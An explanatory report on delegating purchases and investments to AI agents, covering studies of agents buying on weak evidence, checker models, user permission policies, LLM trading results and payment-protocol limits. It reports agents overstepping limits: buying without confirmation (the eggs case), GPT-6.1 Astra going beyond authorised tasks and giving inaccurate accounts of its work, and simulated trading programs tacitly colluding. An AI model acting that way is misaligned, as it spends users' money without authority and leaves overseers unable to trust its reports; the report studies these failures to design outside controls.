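The last row resembles the £600 hotel stay. Under the most permissive instruction, the models went ahead with a non-refundable booking about nine times in ten. People agreed more about final sales than about any other problem, and nearly all wanted the agent to confirm first.

A shopper who types "don't bother checking" while thinking about returnable socks may not mean it to cover a non-refundable hotel, but a single standing instruction has to cover both. It is fair to object that the shopper has still given permission. The experiment can't show how many participants would have accepted a final sale after saying that, because they judged each case once, not separately for each instruction.

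Behavior also varied widely between models. With weak evidence and the most permissive instruction, the Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held back from buying nearly every time, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost never did. The more careful models more often declined purchases that people would have allowed. Low-stock warnings raised the rate of purchases on weak evidence by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 40 for one model.

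In 60% of purchases made on weak evidence, the model bought even though it had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting, so misreading doesn't explain most of these purchases. Models also bought 89% of items described as a poor match for the shopper's taste, while human labelers allowed such purchases only 29% of the time.

### A second model that checks the evidence

Because an agent may ignore its own doubts, Shimizu and colleagues tried having a separate, cheaper model decide whether the agent can go ahead. Just before a purchase, this model checks whether the product information settles the shopper's stated concern. If it doesn't, the agent must ask the shopper. For a buyer with wide feet, the word "comfortable" would not be enough, but a suitable width measurement would let the order through.

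The check stopped every purchase based on weak evidence, for all sixteen models and under all five instructions. A system that relied on the agent's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60% of these purchases. Under the most permissive instruction, the check triggered 181 questions across the whole test, compared with 657 for a system that confirmed every purchase. The check triggered questions about only 2% of purchases with good evidence.

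The checker was in the same class as GPT-5-mini, which was one of the worst at holding back when it was the shopper. A model that buys recklessly can apparently still be a good checker if it only has to judge the evidence. This makes sense if pressure to finish the purchase causes many of the mistakes.

The perfect score should be treated with some caution, though, because the researchers wrote the good and bad evidence themselves, which probably made the difference clearer than it would be on a real product page. They also applied the checker to decisions the models had already made, instead of running it in a live shop. The checker also looks only at evidence about the product, so if a hotel's reviews confirm that the rooms are quiet, it will let a guest who worries about noise book a £600 non-refundable room, even if her dates might change.

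### Learning one person's limits

Participants often disagreed about how far the agent should go. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about price and poor matches to a user's taste, so a developer who averages everyone's answers will set the wrong limit for many users.

Shimizu and colleagues therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers. Each model assigns weights to the features of a purchase, such as whether it can be returned, and combines them into a probability that the person would allow automatic buying. With 30 to 40 of a person's answers, the model typically predicted 79% of their other decisions about whether the agent could buy alone, though this ranged from 61% to 93% between people.

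Always guessing a person's more common answer was right 68% of the time, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. A version with separate thresholds for clothes and hotels reached 78%. Only 65% of the purchases it would have made automatically were ones the person would have allowed, and the person wanted to stop or check the rest. It still did better than the best single combination of model and instruction, which scored 72% overall and 56% on the purchases it would have made.

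The limits didn't carry over from one kind of shopping to another. For the participant who judged every case, a model trained only on clothes or only on hotels predicted 83% to 91% of answers in that category, but only about 32% in the other. This is one person's data, but it fits the wider pattern, in which people allowed automatic purchase in 50% of hotel cases and 25% of fashion cases. Accenture's interviewee felt differently about hotels, which is another reason not to guess someone's limits from the category alone.

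The researchers also turned each person's answers into a short written policy, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and gave it to the agents. The table shows how often five of the models bought automatically when that person would not have allowed it.

| Model | Unauthorised purchases without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
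| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

Across all sixteen models, the rate fell from 39–87% to 11–48%. The models asked for confirmation in 32% of cases, up from 4%, though people had wanted this in about half. They also became too cautious in some cases, missing 36% of the purchases that people would have allowed, up from 15%.

For the rates without a policy, the researchers used a prompt that pushed the models to buy. In the prompt, the shopper had delegated the purchase, did not want interruptions unless they were truly necessary, and would not consider a recommendation a completed task. Real shopping agents may have more cautious instructions. The rates with a policy may be better than they would be on new cases, because the researchers tested each policy on the same cases they had used to write it. Those rates measure how well a model follows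 a person's rules, but a new product could fall outside those rules.

These results all come from fifteen people in the researchers' own network who were pretending to be someone else. Two of them co-wrote the paper, but leaving those two out didn't change the main results. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could come from people changing their minds rather than having different standards. But the answers aren't pure noise, because a person's earlier answers help to predict their later ones. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the percentages, which come from invented cases with no money at stake. ZOZO's parent business sells clothes, so the finding that agents buy too readily isn't obviously self-serving, though a test by researchers outside retail would be more convincing.

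### When people write the rules themselves

A simpler way to get a personal policy is to ask the user for one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with having the agent ask for approval as it works. The 113 US participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks the participants had set and 7 were overreach, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

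One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI reviews first | Own rules |
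|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action. They also blocked about 14 points less than the AI-reviewed group, but that difference could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons.

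The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", including 31 of the 35 about spending, and then usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

One reason may be that the categories were too broad. A rule about spending money had to cover both an airport ride the participant had requested and a lounge pass nobody had mentioned, so neither "allow" nor "never" worked well. But this can't be the only reason, because 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" rather than "never" for reading private information, which the agent didn't need to do for any of the tasks.

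The same lounge pass looked more acceptable to people who had written rules, which is harder to explain. They may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed some kind of check. Yan's experiment can't test this, because people in that group saw only the actions their rules sent back to them. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after random assignment had finished, although the result was similar without them.

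The people who answered the most prompts were the most likely to reject overreach. This complicates the case for tiers, which rests on the idea that people pay more attention when an agent asks less often. However, they made all 18 decisions in a couple of minutes, which is too short to reveal the approval fatigue that might set in over months.

The earlier assumption that people catch 80% of errors was probably optimistic. Participants rejected the lounge pass 68% of the time when they approved every action, and 39% of the time when they had written rules. If the guest catches only 39% of errors (q = 0.39), asking her about the £600 hotel saves £11.70 on average instead of £24. That is still well worth 50p of her time, but her approval prevents fewer than half of the mistakes. These catch rates may be too low, since some participants perhaps decided they wanted the lounge pass, especially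 as they weren't paying for it.

Participants felt similarly in control under all three systems, so a developer can't use that feeling to judge whether the limits work. Yan suggests the agent could instead learn narrower rules from repeated approvals and ask the user to confirm them. For example, if the runner has approved the same £4 socks five times, the agent could offer to reorder them automatically and keep asking about everything else. That would be a practical way to collect the 30 or 40 answers that Shimizu and colleagues' method needs, without making the runner fill in a questionnaire before buying anything.

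### Ranking, adverts and first offers

An agent can stay within its mandate and still choose badly. *Preference Is Not Permission* tested models on one product at a time, while a real shop lists dozens and has its own reasons for putting some at the top.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, first released in 2025, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They randomly rearranged the products and changed their prices, ratings, reviews and labels to measure how each affected the agent's choice. All the models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. They were less likely to buy a product labelled "sponsored" and more likely to buy one the shop endorsed. They also preferred lower prices and better ratings, though how strongly varied widely between models.

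This is consistent with the finding that models largely ignore prices below the ceiling. An agent can choose the cheaper of two pairs when it compares them, yet be just as likely to buy either one when shown it alone. The runner therefore benefits from having the agent compare several pairs. She may also get different shoes under the same mandate if the developer replaces the model.

Sellers can also adapt to AI buyers. In the same mock shop, an AI model working for a seller made small changes to product descriptions, and some of those products gained substantial market share among the AI buyers. The runner's agent could keep to a price she had approved and still choose a shoe because its description was the one best written for AI buyers.

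Microsoft researchers found a different weakness in agents they tested in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality.

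These models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may wait for more offers before buying. The runner could require her agent to collect three offers before it pays. That requirement is more useful than an instruction to "find the best deal" because software can check whether the agent has met it before the payment goes through.

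## What does the evidence say about letting agents invest?

People delegated investment decisions long before AI agents existed, and investment services already come in three grades of authority.

| Service | What the client decides | What the firm decides | Nearest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution-only | What to trade, how much and when | How to carry out the order | Assist |
| Advised | Whether to accept each recommendation | What to recommend | Recommend, or act with approval if one tap places the trades |
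| Discretionary | Her aims, the risk she will take and the terms of the mandate | Each trade | Act within limits |

With an execution-only service, the client works out the £6,000 rebalancing trade herself and sends the order. An adviser proposes the trade and waits for her answer, and a discretionary manager makes it and tells her afterwards. Suitability rules apply to advice and discretionary management.

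A *robo-adviser* is software that builds and maintains a portfolio by fixed rules. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) classes robo-advice as an older kind of automation than agents that plan, use tools and take instructions in ordinary language. Many robo-advisers are discretionary, which means that once the client has answered questions about her aims and tolerance for loss, the software buys funds and rebalances them without asking her. Others calculate the trades and wait for the client to approve them.

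### What robo-advice did for investors

One of the most detailed studies, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018), followed clients of an Indian broker that introduced a "Portfolio Optimizer" in July 2015. The tool started with the shares a client already held and could add up to 15 others that the broker considered easy to trade. From three years of daily prices, it calculated the mix with the highest expected Sharpe ratio, which is the return above cash divided by how much the portfolio's value fluctuates. The client could then place all the trades with one click.

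The investors who gained had put everything into a few companies. People with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their returns improved relative to the market. People with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, paid more in trading fees and earned no better returns. Across all users, monthly fees rose by 155 rupees, or about 15%. The tool also made people about 30% less prone to selling their winners while keeping their losers.

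Comparing the same people before and after they start using the tool can mislead, because some may start using it when they have already decided to reorganise their savings. The researchers therefore compared clients who answered a sales call from the broker and used the tool during it with clients the broker called on the same day who didn't pick up. Most of the results held, but an important one, the fall in portfolio volatility, did not. Volatility had fallen by about two percentage points a year relative to the market's in the before-and-after comparison, but there was no significant change among the called clients.

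Even this comparison isn't quite random, since it leaves out clients who answered the call and declined but includes clients who missed the call and would have declined. The journal version, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), still reports lower volatility and better returns for people who began with few shares. The evidence for better diversification seems solid, but the reduction in risk is less certain.

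Studies of American services reach similar conclusions. In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied people who had managed their own money before joining a large US robo-adviser. After joining, these clients moved into index funds, held fewer separate investments, relied less on companies from their own country and paid lower fees, all of which contributed to higher Sharpe ratios. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* describes such a service at Vanguard, which charges at most 0.30% a year for advice, or £18 on £6,000. The service also gives clients access to human advisers, so the benefits may not all come from the software.

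In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) found that when a major US robo-adviser cut its minimum account size, middle-class investors joined but poor ones did not. They estimate that the new clients became moderately better off, and that middle-aged investors gained three times as much as millennials. These estimates rely on an economic model of investors' preferences, so they are less certain than the finding about who joined.

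Most of the gains in these studies came from spreading money more widely, paying less and sticking to a plan, none of which requires predicting which share will rise next. An agent built on a language model could offer the same benefits if it follows similar rules, but developers often want it to pick investments too.

### Why a model can seem to predict the past

The usual way to test an investment strategy is a *backtest*, which uses past prices to calculate what the strategy would have earned. Backtests can mislead when the strategy comes from a language model, because the model's training text may include what happened next. For example, a model trained on text up to 2025 has been trained on articles about which shares fell in 2022. If a tester gives it the data for January 2022 and asks what to sell, it can draw its answer from those articles instead of from the data.

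Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how well GPT-5.6 Luna could recall past share price moves. Wang gave the model no market data and asked how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance.

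Testers can hide company names and dates to keep a model from recalling what happened, but some clues remain. Remembering the past also doesn't always help a model make a profit. In Wang's tests, showing the model real names didn't improve its forecasts. Testing a model on months after its training data ends is safer.

Filing news by date alone can create the same illusion. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. A backtest that ignores the time lets the agent "buy" at the 16:00 price, before the news existed. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and bets against the share after bad news. With news filed by date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade, or about £19 on £6,000. When it could use news only from the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade, or about £4.

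A live contest avoids both problems, because nobody has seen the future prices, but it is usually too short to tell skill from luck. LiveTradeBench, for example, ran for 50 trading days. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and its yearly results typically vary by 10 points around that average. Over 50 days, its skill would add about 0.4 points, while luck would typically add or subtract 4.5. If ten agents with no skill entered and their luck was independent, the one at the top of the leaderboard would still finish about 7 points ahead of the market on average.

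Also, no one can rerun the contest to check the results. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that a language model can trade very differently from one run to the next, even with settings meant to remove randomness. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 points apart on average. By comparison, the best and worst of his six models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

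### What happened when language models picked shares

Early reports of success have not held up well. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, with ordinary broker's commissions. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over six months from October 2022. In the retest, FinMem made 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both results beat holding Tesla shares, which lost 20%. But holding Netflix shares made 43%, more than either version of FinMem made by trading them.

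They then built a longer test called FINSABER, which covers two decades and includes companies that later failed or left the stock exchange. On shares picked at random, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost slightly. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year against 9.9% for buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was lower on average. The agents tended to take too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell. Memory of those two decades should have helped the agents, if anything, so it can't explain the poor results.

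Wang's own test is stricter about time and uses newer models. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta traded 56 large US shares, deciding once every five trading days and paying realistic costs. The table shows returns from the runs with hidden names.

| | 2026, to 11 November | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's average | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
| Worst model's average | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |
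| Fund that tracks the S&P 500 index | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 shares in equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

Three of the models had training data that ended before 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 6.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 7.2% and the small Llama 3.2 3B lost 0.6%. None of them matched the index fund.

All six models lost less than the index in 2022, but they kept over half their money in cash on average, so their smaller losses don't by themselves show skill. *Beta* measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. When the market falls, a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to fall by about half as much. *Alpha* is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market, and to styles such as growth shares, would have earned. Across 91 runs, no alpha was statistically significant.

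That result alone proves little, because a single run could have detected only an alpha of roughly 14% a year or more. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%), a loss of £138 a year on £6,000. The individual trades did about as well as trades in a random company from the same industry on the same day.

The agents were worst at judging when to hold shares. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February, 14% when it hit bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery. An investor rebalancing to keep a fixed mix of assets would have bought shares in March.

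Some of this evidence makes the agents look worse than they were. Wang compared them with five simple rules, but nobody knew in advance that the trend-following rule would win, and another of the five lost 6.5% in 2026. The 56 shares are also those of today's largest companies, which inflates the returns of any strategy that held all of them in 2020. The six models were small or mid-size and used public prices and headlines, so the most capable models, or agents with better data, may do better.

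Other recent tests give little reason to expect agents to invest profitably. *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents on options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price, and typical returns were negative in every task. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a live contest in US shares that began in November 2025 with $10,000 of simulated money per agent. Models that explained finance well often failed to trade profitably.

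Returns also don't show how an agent reached its decisions. In *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), 13 models traded Chinese shares in real time. The paper found at least one gap in how the models reached their decisions at 73% of the 1,070 points where they traded, most often because the available evidence didn't support the trade. The best model had gaps at 52% of its trading points. An agent can make money on a trade it had no good reason to make, and its owner would be wrong to trust it more as a result.

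### Agents with their owners' money

The largest record of agents trading real money comes from the company that ran them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day tournament held in February and March of that year. Users funded 3,505 agents, all running the same Qwen model, to trade 12 *memecoins*, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble. 16% of the accounts finished with a profit, and the median account lost about half its value.

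The tournament was deliberately harsh. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling lost about 4.5% of the money even if the price didn't move, and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest coin. We can learn little from it about how an agent would manage an index fund. Still, the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate its customers' losses.

Its second system ran from June to August 2026 and traded *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow an asset's price and let traders take positions much larger than their deposit. Most accounts used simulated money at live prices. Over one week in August, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well human traders do, but the simulation also overstated the agents' results by leaving out some real costs.

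The agents typically borrowed enough to open positions five times the size of their deposits, whether the market was calm or volatile. At that size, a fall of about 20% uses up the deposit and the exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called a *liquidation*. Liquidations ended 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses.

Agents that worked out and stated how far they were from liquidation before trading took positions just as large as those that didn't, and were liquidated more often. The agents' borrowing depended mostly on a risk setting their owners had chosen. In Wang's tests, no model borrowed even though its account allowed it to. The same kind of agent can therefore look prudent or reckless depending on the system around it.

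A better model may not solve this. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in decision quality. Running the situations cost about $204 with Claude Fable 5 and about $8 with a Qwen model.

### Six tasks, six different answers

"Investing" covers tasks that call for very different kinds of judgement, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

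| Task | What supports or limits delegation | Highest level the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing to a fixed mix | Long practice with robo-advisers; anyone can check the sum | Act within limits |
| Moving idle cash between the client's own accounts | Few direct tests, but mistakes are cheap and visible | Act within limits |
| Harvesting tax losses | Suits constant monitoring; fails if the agent misses an account | Act within limits if it sees every taxable account, otherwise act with approval |
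| Selecting securities | No reliable skill in recent tests | Recommend |
| Investing borrowed money | Position sizes that ignore risk; losses can exceed the deposit | Recommend |
| Changing the client's goals | Only the client knows what she wants | Assist |

To rebalance, the agent only has to compare the current mix of assets with the target and trade the difference. Ordinary software can do this, so the language model only has to interpret the instruction and explain the result. Asking investors for approval first may even do harm. In March 2020, rebalancing would have meant buying shares after a steep fall, and many investors would have refused out of fear.

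Language models also seem to follow simple investment rules. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its share in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. He measured average holdings, not how often the agent broke the rule, so a client would still want a check outside the model. Of the 87 owners in the memecoin tournament who used only the settings and never the chat, 41% made a profit. They may have been more careful people, but the result doesn't suggest that chatting with an agent helps.

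The case for letting agents move idle cash without approval rests more on reasoning than on trials. Waiting for approval usually costs more than choosing a slightly worse account, as with the saver whose £6,000 earned 1%. The mandate should name the accounts the agent can use, all belonging to the saver, and set a minimum balance to leave for bills. It shouldn't let the agent move idle cash into investments that can fall in value.

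Tax-loss harvesting means selling an investment at a loss to reduce the tax on other gains. Suppose the client paid £6,000 for a fund that is now worth £4,500. If she has enough taxable gains elsewhere and pays 24% on them, selling saves her £360. She can stay invested by putting the £4,500 into a similar fund. But if she later sells that fund for £6,000, she has an extra £1,500 taxable gain, so part of the saving may be only temporary.

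*Robo-advising* (2019) argues that software suits this job because it requires watching the portfolio continuously. The main danger is a purchase the agent doesn't know about. If another of her taxable accounts buys the same fund within 30 days, UK tax rules match the sale with that purchase, which can remove most of the loss. A second agent that reinvests her dividends could cause this even if each agent does its own task correctly.

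Asking a client to approve securities trades protects her less than it seems to. She can reject a company she dislikes or a trade that is too large, but like the agent, she probably can't tell which shares will fall. An agent that recommends trades should therefore also show her the cost and past performance of an index fund. Someone who enjoys the gamble could still reasonably let an agent trade alone with £200 she can afford to lose, even if the agent has no skill.

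Even the client's own decision to borrow is a weak safeguard, since the owners in Barton and colleagues' second system had chosen their own risk settings. Requiring her to arrange the loan separately would at least stop one careless setting from applying to every later trade.

Goals are different because no record of returns could show that an agent should change them. If an agent moves her house deposit into shares and they rise, she was still exposed to a loss she couldn't afford. Agents can also lose track of goals. Barton and colleagues found one that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and still cited it three weeks later. An agent can show her how retiring two years later would affect her income, but she should make the change herself. The £60,000 pension transfer is also a change of goal, because it exchanges a guaranteed income for a different aim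 and a different risk.

### When many agents make the same trade

A client's limit is there to protect her, and it can work perfectly while thousands of similar agents cause a problem together. One common estimate, which Wang uses for trading costs, is that an order moves the price by

σ × √(Q ÷ V),

where σ is the share's typical daily price move, Q is the size of the order and V is the amount that normally changes hands in a day. Suppose σ is 1% and V is £60 million.

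| Clients selling £6,000 on the same day | Total sold | Price move | Cost to each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6,000 | 0.01% | £0.60 |
| 1,000 | £6 million | 0.32% | £19 |
| 10,000 | £60 million | 1% | £60 |

The formula is less reliable for very large orders, and the costs would be far smaller for a big index fund. But every client in the last row has stayed within a £6,000 limit. The firm that runs the agents can see the problem and spread the sales over ten days. That would cut the cost to about £19 per client if the price recovered overnight, though part of the price change often lasts.

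Agents in the memecoin tournament crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. The company also counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, and the agents' portfolios grew more alike over the three weeks.

Part of the cause may be the information shown to the agents. In the second system, a screen listed nine assets that had moved sharply or traded heavily. Agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in these assets, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. They were 1.75 times as likely to pick the day's third-ranked gainer, which appeared on the screen, as the fourth-ranked, which didn't. A design choice like this can push thousands of agents toward the same assets even if their owners want different things.

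There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary markets would behave like this. With only 12 coins to choose from and one model behind every account, the accounts' choices were almost certain to overlap. In 93% of trades, other traders took the opposite side within the same five minutes. A language model can also choose differently when given the same situation again. When Barton and colleagues gave two Qwen models each situation three times and made them choose a trade, the models' choices changed in 90% to 95% of situations.

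But Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in only 35%. A client may prefer a consistent agent because she can predict what it will do. But if a million people use it, its consistency makes them more likely to trade together. Using different vendors may not add much variety, since Wang's agents as a group cut their shareholdings sharply in the 2020 crash. Those trades were simulated and couldn't move prices, but real ones on a large scale could have made the fall worse.

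### Could agents learn to keep prices wrong?

Agents might also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. In their 2025 working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market where the few well-informed traders were programs that learned by trial and error which trades were most profitable. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they learned to earn more than they would have in full competition.

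An invented example shows why buying fewer shares can be more profitable. Two programs have information that a share trading at £9 is worth £10. The price rises by £1 for every 300 shares they buy between them, and both pay the final price.

| | Final price | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each buys 100 shares | £9.67 | £33.33 | £33.33 |
| Each buys 75 shares | £9.50 | £37.50 | £37.50 |
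| The first buys 100, the second 75 | £9.58 | £41.67 | £31.25 |

Trading programs do better if they all hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which the programs came to hold back anyway. In some markets, they learned a kind of punishment. When a sudden price move suggested that one program had traded too heavily, the others traded heavily for a while, which made it unprofitable to stop holding back. In other markets, the cause was closer to a flaw in learning. A program that lost money on a large trade through bad luck wrongly learned to avoid large trades. If every program makes this mistake, they all hold back without any threat of punishment.

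Investors outside the group lose because the price stays further from the share's true value. Anyone who sells at £9.50 gets 17p less than in the competitive case.

This is much harder to achieve in a real market. The simulated programs learned over a huge number of rounds in a market whose rules stayed the same, while real conditions change and mistakes cost money. Only a few programs took part in the simulation, but in a real market newcomers would notice the profit and trade until it was gone. Most language-model agents also follow instructions rather than retrain on the results of their own trades, and an agent that rebalances savings has no secret information to exploit.

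Collusion is more plausible among a few trading firms that use similar learning programs in a thinly traded market. It would be hard to prove, because competition investigators usually look for an agreement between the parties, and here there would be none. A regulator could instead run the firms' programs together in a simulated market and measure whether they trade less than competing programs should.

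## How can limits be enforced outside the model?

If a user types "never spend more than £65" into her agent's settings, the language model processes that instruction along with everything else it reads, such as product pages and emails, so the instruction only makes overspending less likely. Her bank can enforce the limit by declining any payment above £65 from the agent's card. The bank's software compares two numbers, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent has read.

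Models follow price instructions fairly well. The models that Shimizu and colleagues tested bought only 0.4% of the products priced above the shopper's maximum. But at that rate, an agent that saw 200 overpriced offers would have about a 55% chance of buying at least one, if the decisions were independent, whereas a bank with a working limit would decline any of those purchases.

Agents sometimes skip a confirmation step that their developers built in. Denton's post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, describes a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. A card that required his approval in his banking app would have stopped the purchase.

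More capable models aren't necessarily better at staying within their instructions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, so a user couldn't rely on those accounts to find out whether it had exceeded its authority.

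Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. The model had also become less likely to give up on tasks early, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said that balancing this persistence with safety was difficult. This is plausible, since an agent that keeps trying shops until it finds an item could also keep looking for a way around a limit. These were OpenAI's own tests and neither article gives a failure rate, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents exceed their authority.

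The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, points firms that deploy agents to established controls that follow fixed rules. Such controls could also make agents more useful. Gong argues that the value of this infrastructure comes from widening what people can safely delegate. For example, if an agent's only card can't pay more than £65, its developer can let it be persistent.

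Instructions are still necessary because payment software can't judge whether a shoe is "not too bright" or a hotel room is likely to be quiet.

### One purchase through Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way for agents to prove that they have authority to pay. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on digital signatures, which show which secret key signed a record and whether anyone has changed the record since.

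Suppose the runner is at her phone while the agent buys her a £58 pair of shoes. Following the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a basket. The retailer signs a checkout record that lists the shoes and the total.
2. The agent drafts a *checkout mandate*, which covers what she is buying, and a *payment mandate*, which covers the amount, the retailer and her card.
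3. An approval screen shows her the details. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates with her key.
4. The company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate. It then issues a payment token, which stands in for her card number and works only for this purchase.
5. The retailer checks that the checkout mandate matches the current basket. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same basket.
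6. The processor and the retailer send back signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a short code calculated from the retailer's checkout record. If the agent switched to a £180 pair after she approved the £58 pair, the code would no longer match and the retailer would have to reject the order. According to the documentation for UCP, a related protocol for online checkouts, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

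The approval screen and every check in the list have to run ordinary code, not a language model, even if the retailer uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

### When the runner is away

She can also approve conditions on Monday and leave the agent to buy later. To do this, she signs *open* mandates, which contain limits instead of a particular basket. They also name the agent's key, so another program can't use them. When the agent finds a £58 pair on Wednesday, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase and sends them with hers. The wallet and the retailer then check the purchase against her limits. On the four-level scale, this is *act within limits*, while approving the purchase herself on her phone is *act with approval*.

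AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits she can put on the payment, and a separate list covers the basket. Together, the two lists can express only part of her mandate for shoes.

| Her condition | How the current specification can enforce it |
|---|---|
| At most £65 with delivery | A maximum payment |
| Size 7 | A list of acceptable product codes |
| By Friday | An expiry time, which limits when the agent can buy but not when the parcel arrives |
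| Free returns | No standard condition |

The gap in the last row is serious because the refund terms largely determine how much she could lose. The retailer's signed checkout record can include its returns policy, but none of the standard conditions checks it. A £600 maximum would let the agent book a non-refundable hotel room. The guest could prevent this if the hotel gave each rate its own code and she approved only the codes for refundable rates.

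Developers can add new conditions, such as "refundable until the day before". Any shop or wallet that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, and can ask the user to approve the purchase directly. This is the safe choice, but users may get many requests until most shops support the same conditions.

The agent drafts the conditions, so the runner still has to read them. If it writes £650 instead of £65 and she approves this without looking, every later check will use the wrong figure. A developer could make a similar mistake, because the documentation says to state the maximum payment in cents but one of its examples appears to use dollars. If two companies' software used different units, the limit could be 100 times too high or too low.

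Protection against duplicate purchases is also weaker than it looks. The agent's software must not use the same open mandate for a second order unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. The specification allows wallets to refuse overlapping orders but doesn't require them to. If the agent's software is faulty and the wallet doesn't check, she could end up with a £58 pair from each of two shops.

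One company can fill several or all of the roles. If the agent's developer also runs the wallet and the approval screen, a single fault or break-in could affect both the agent and the checks on it.

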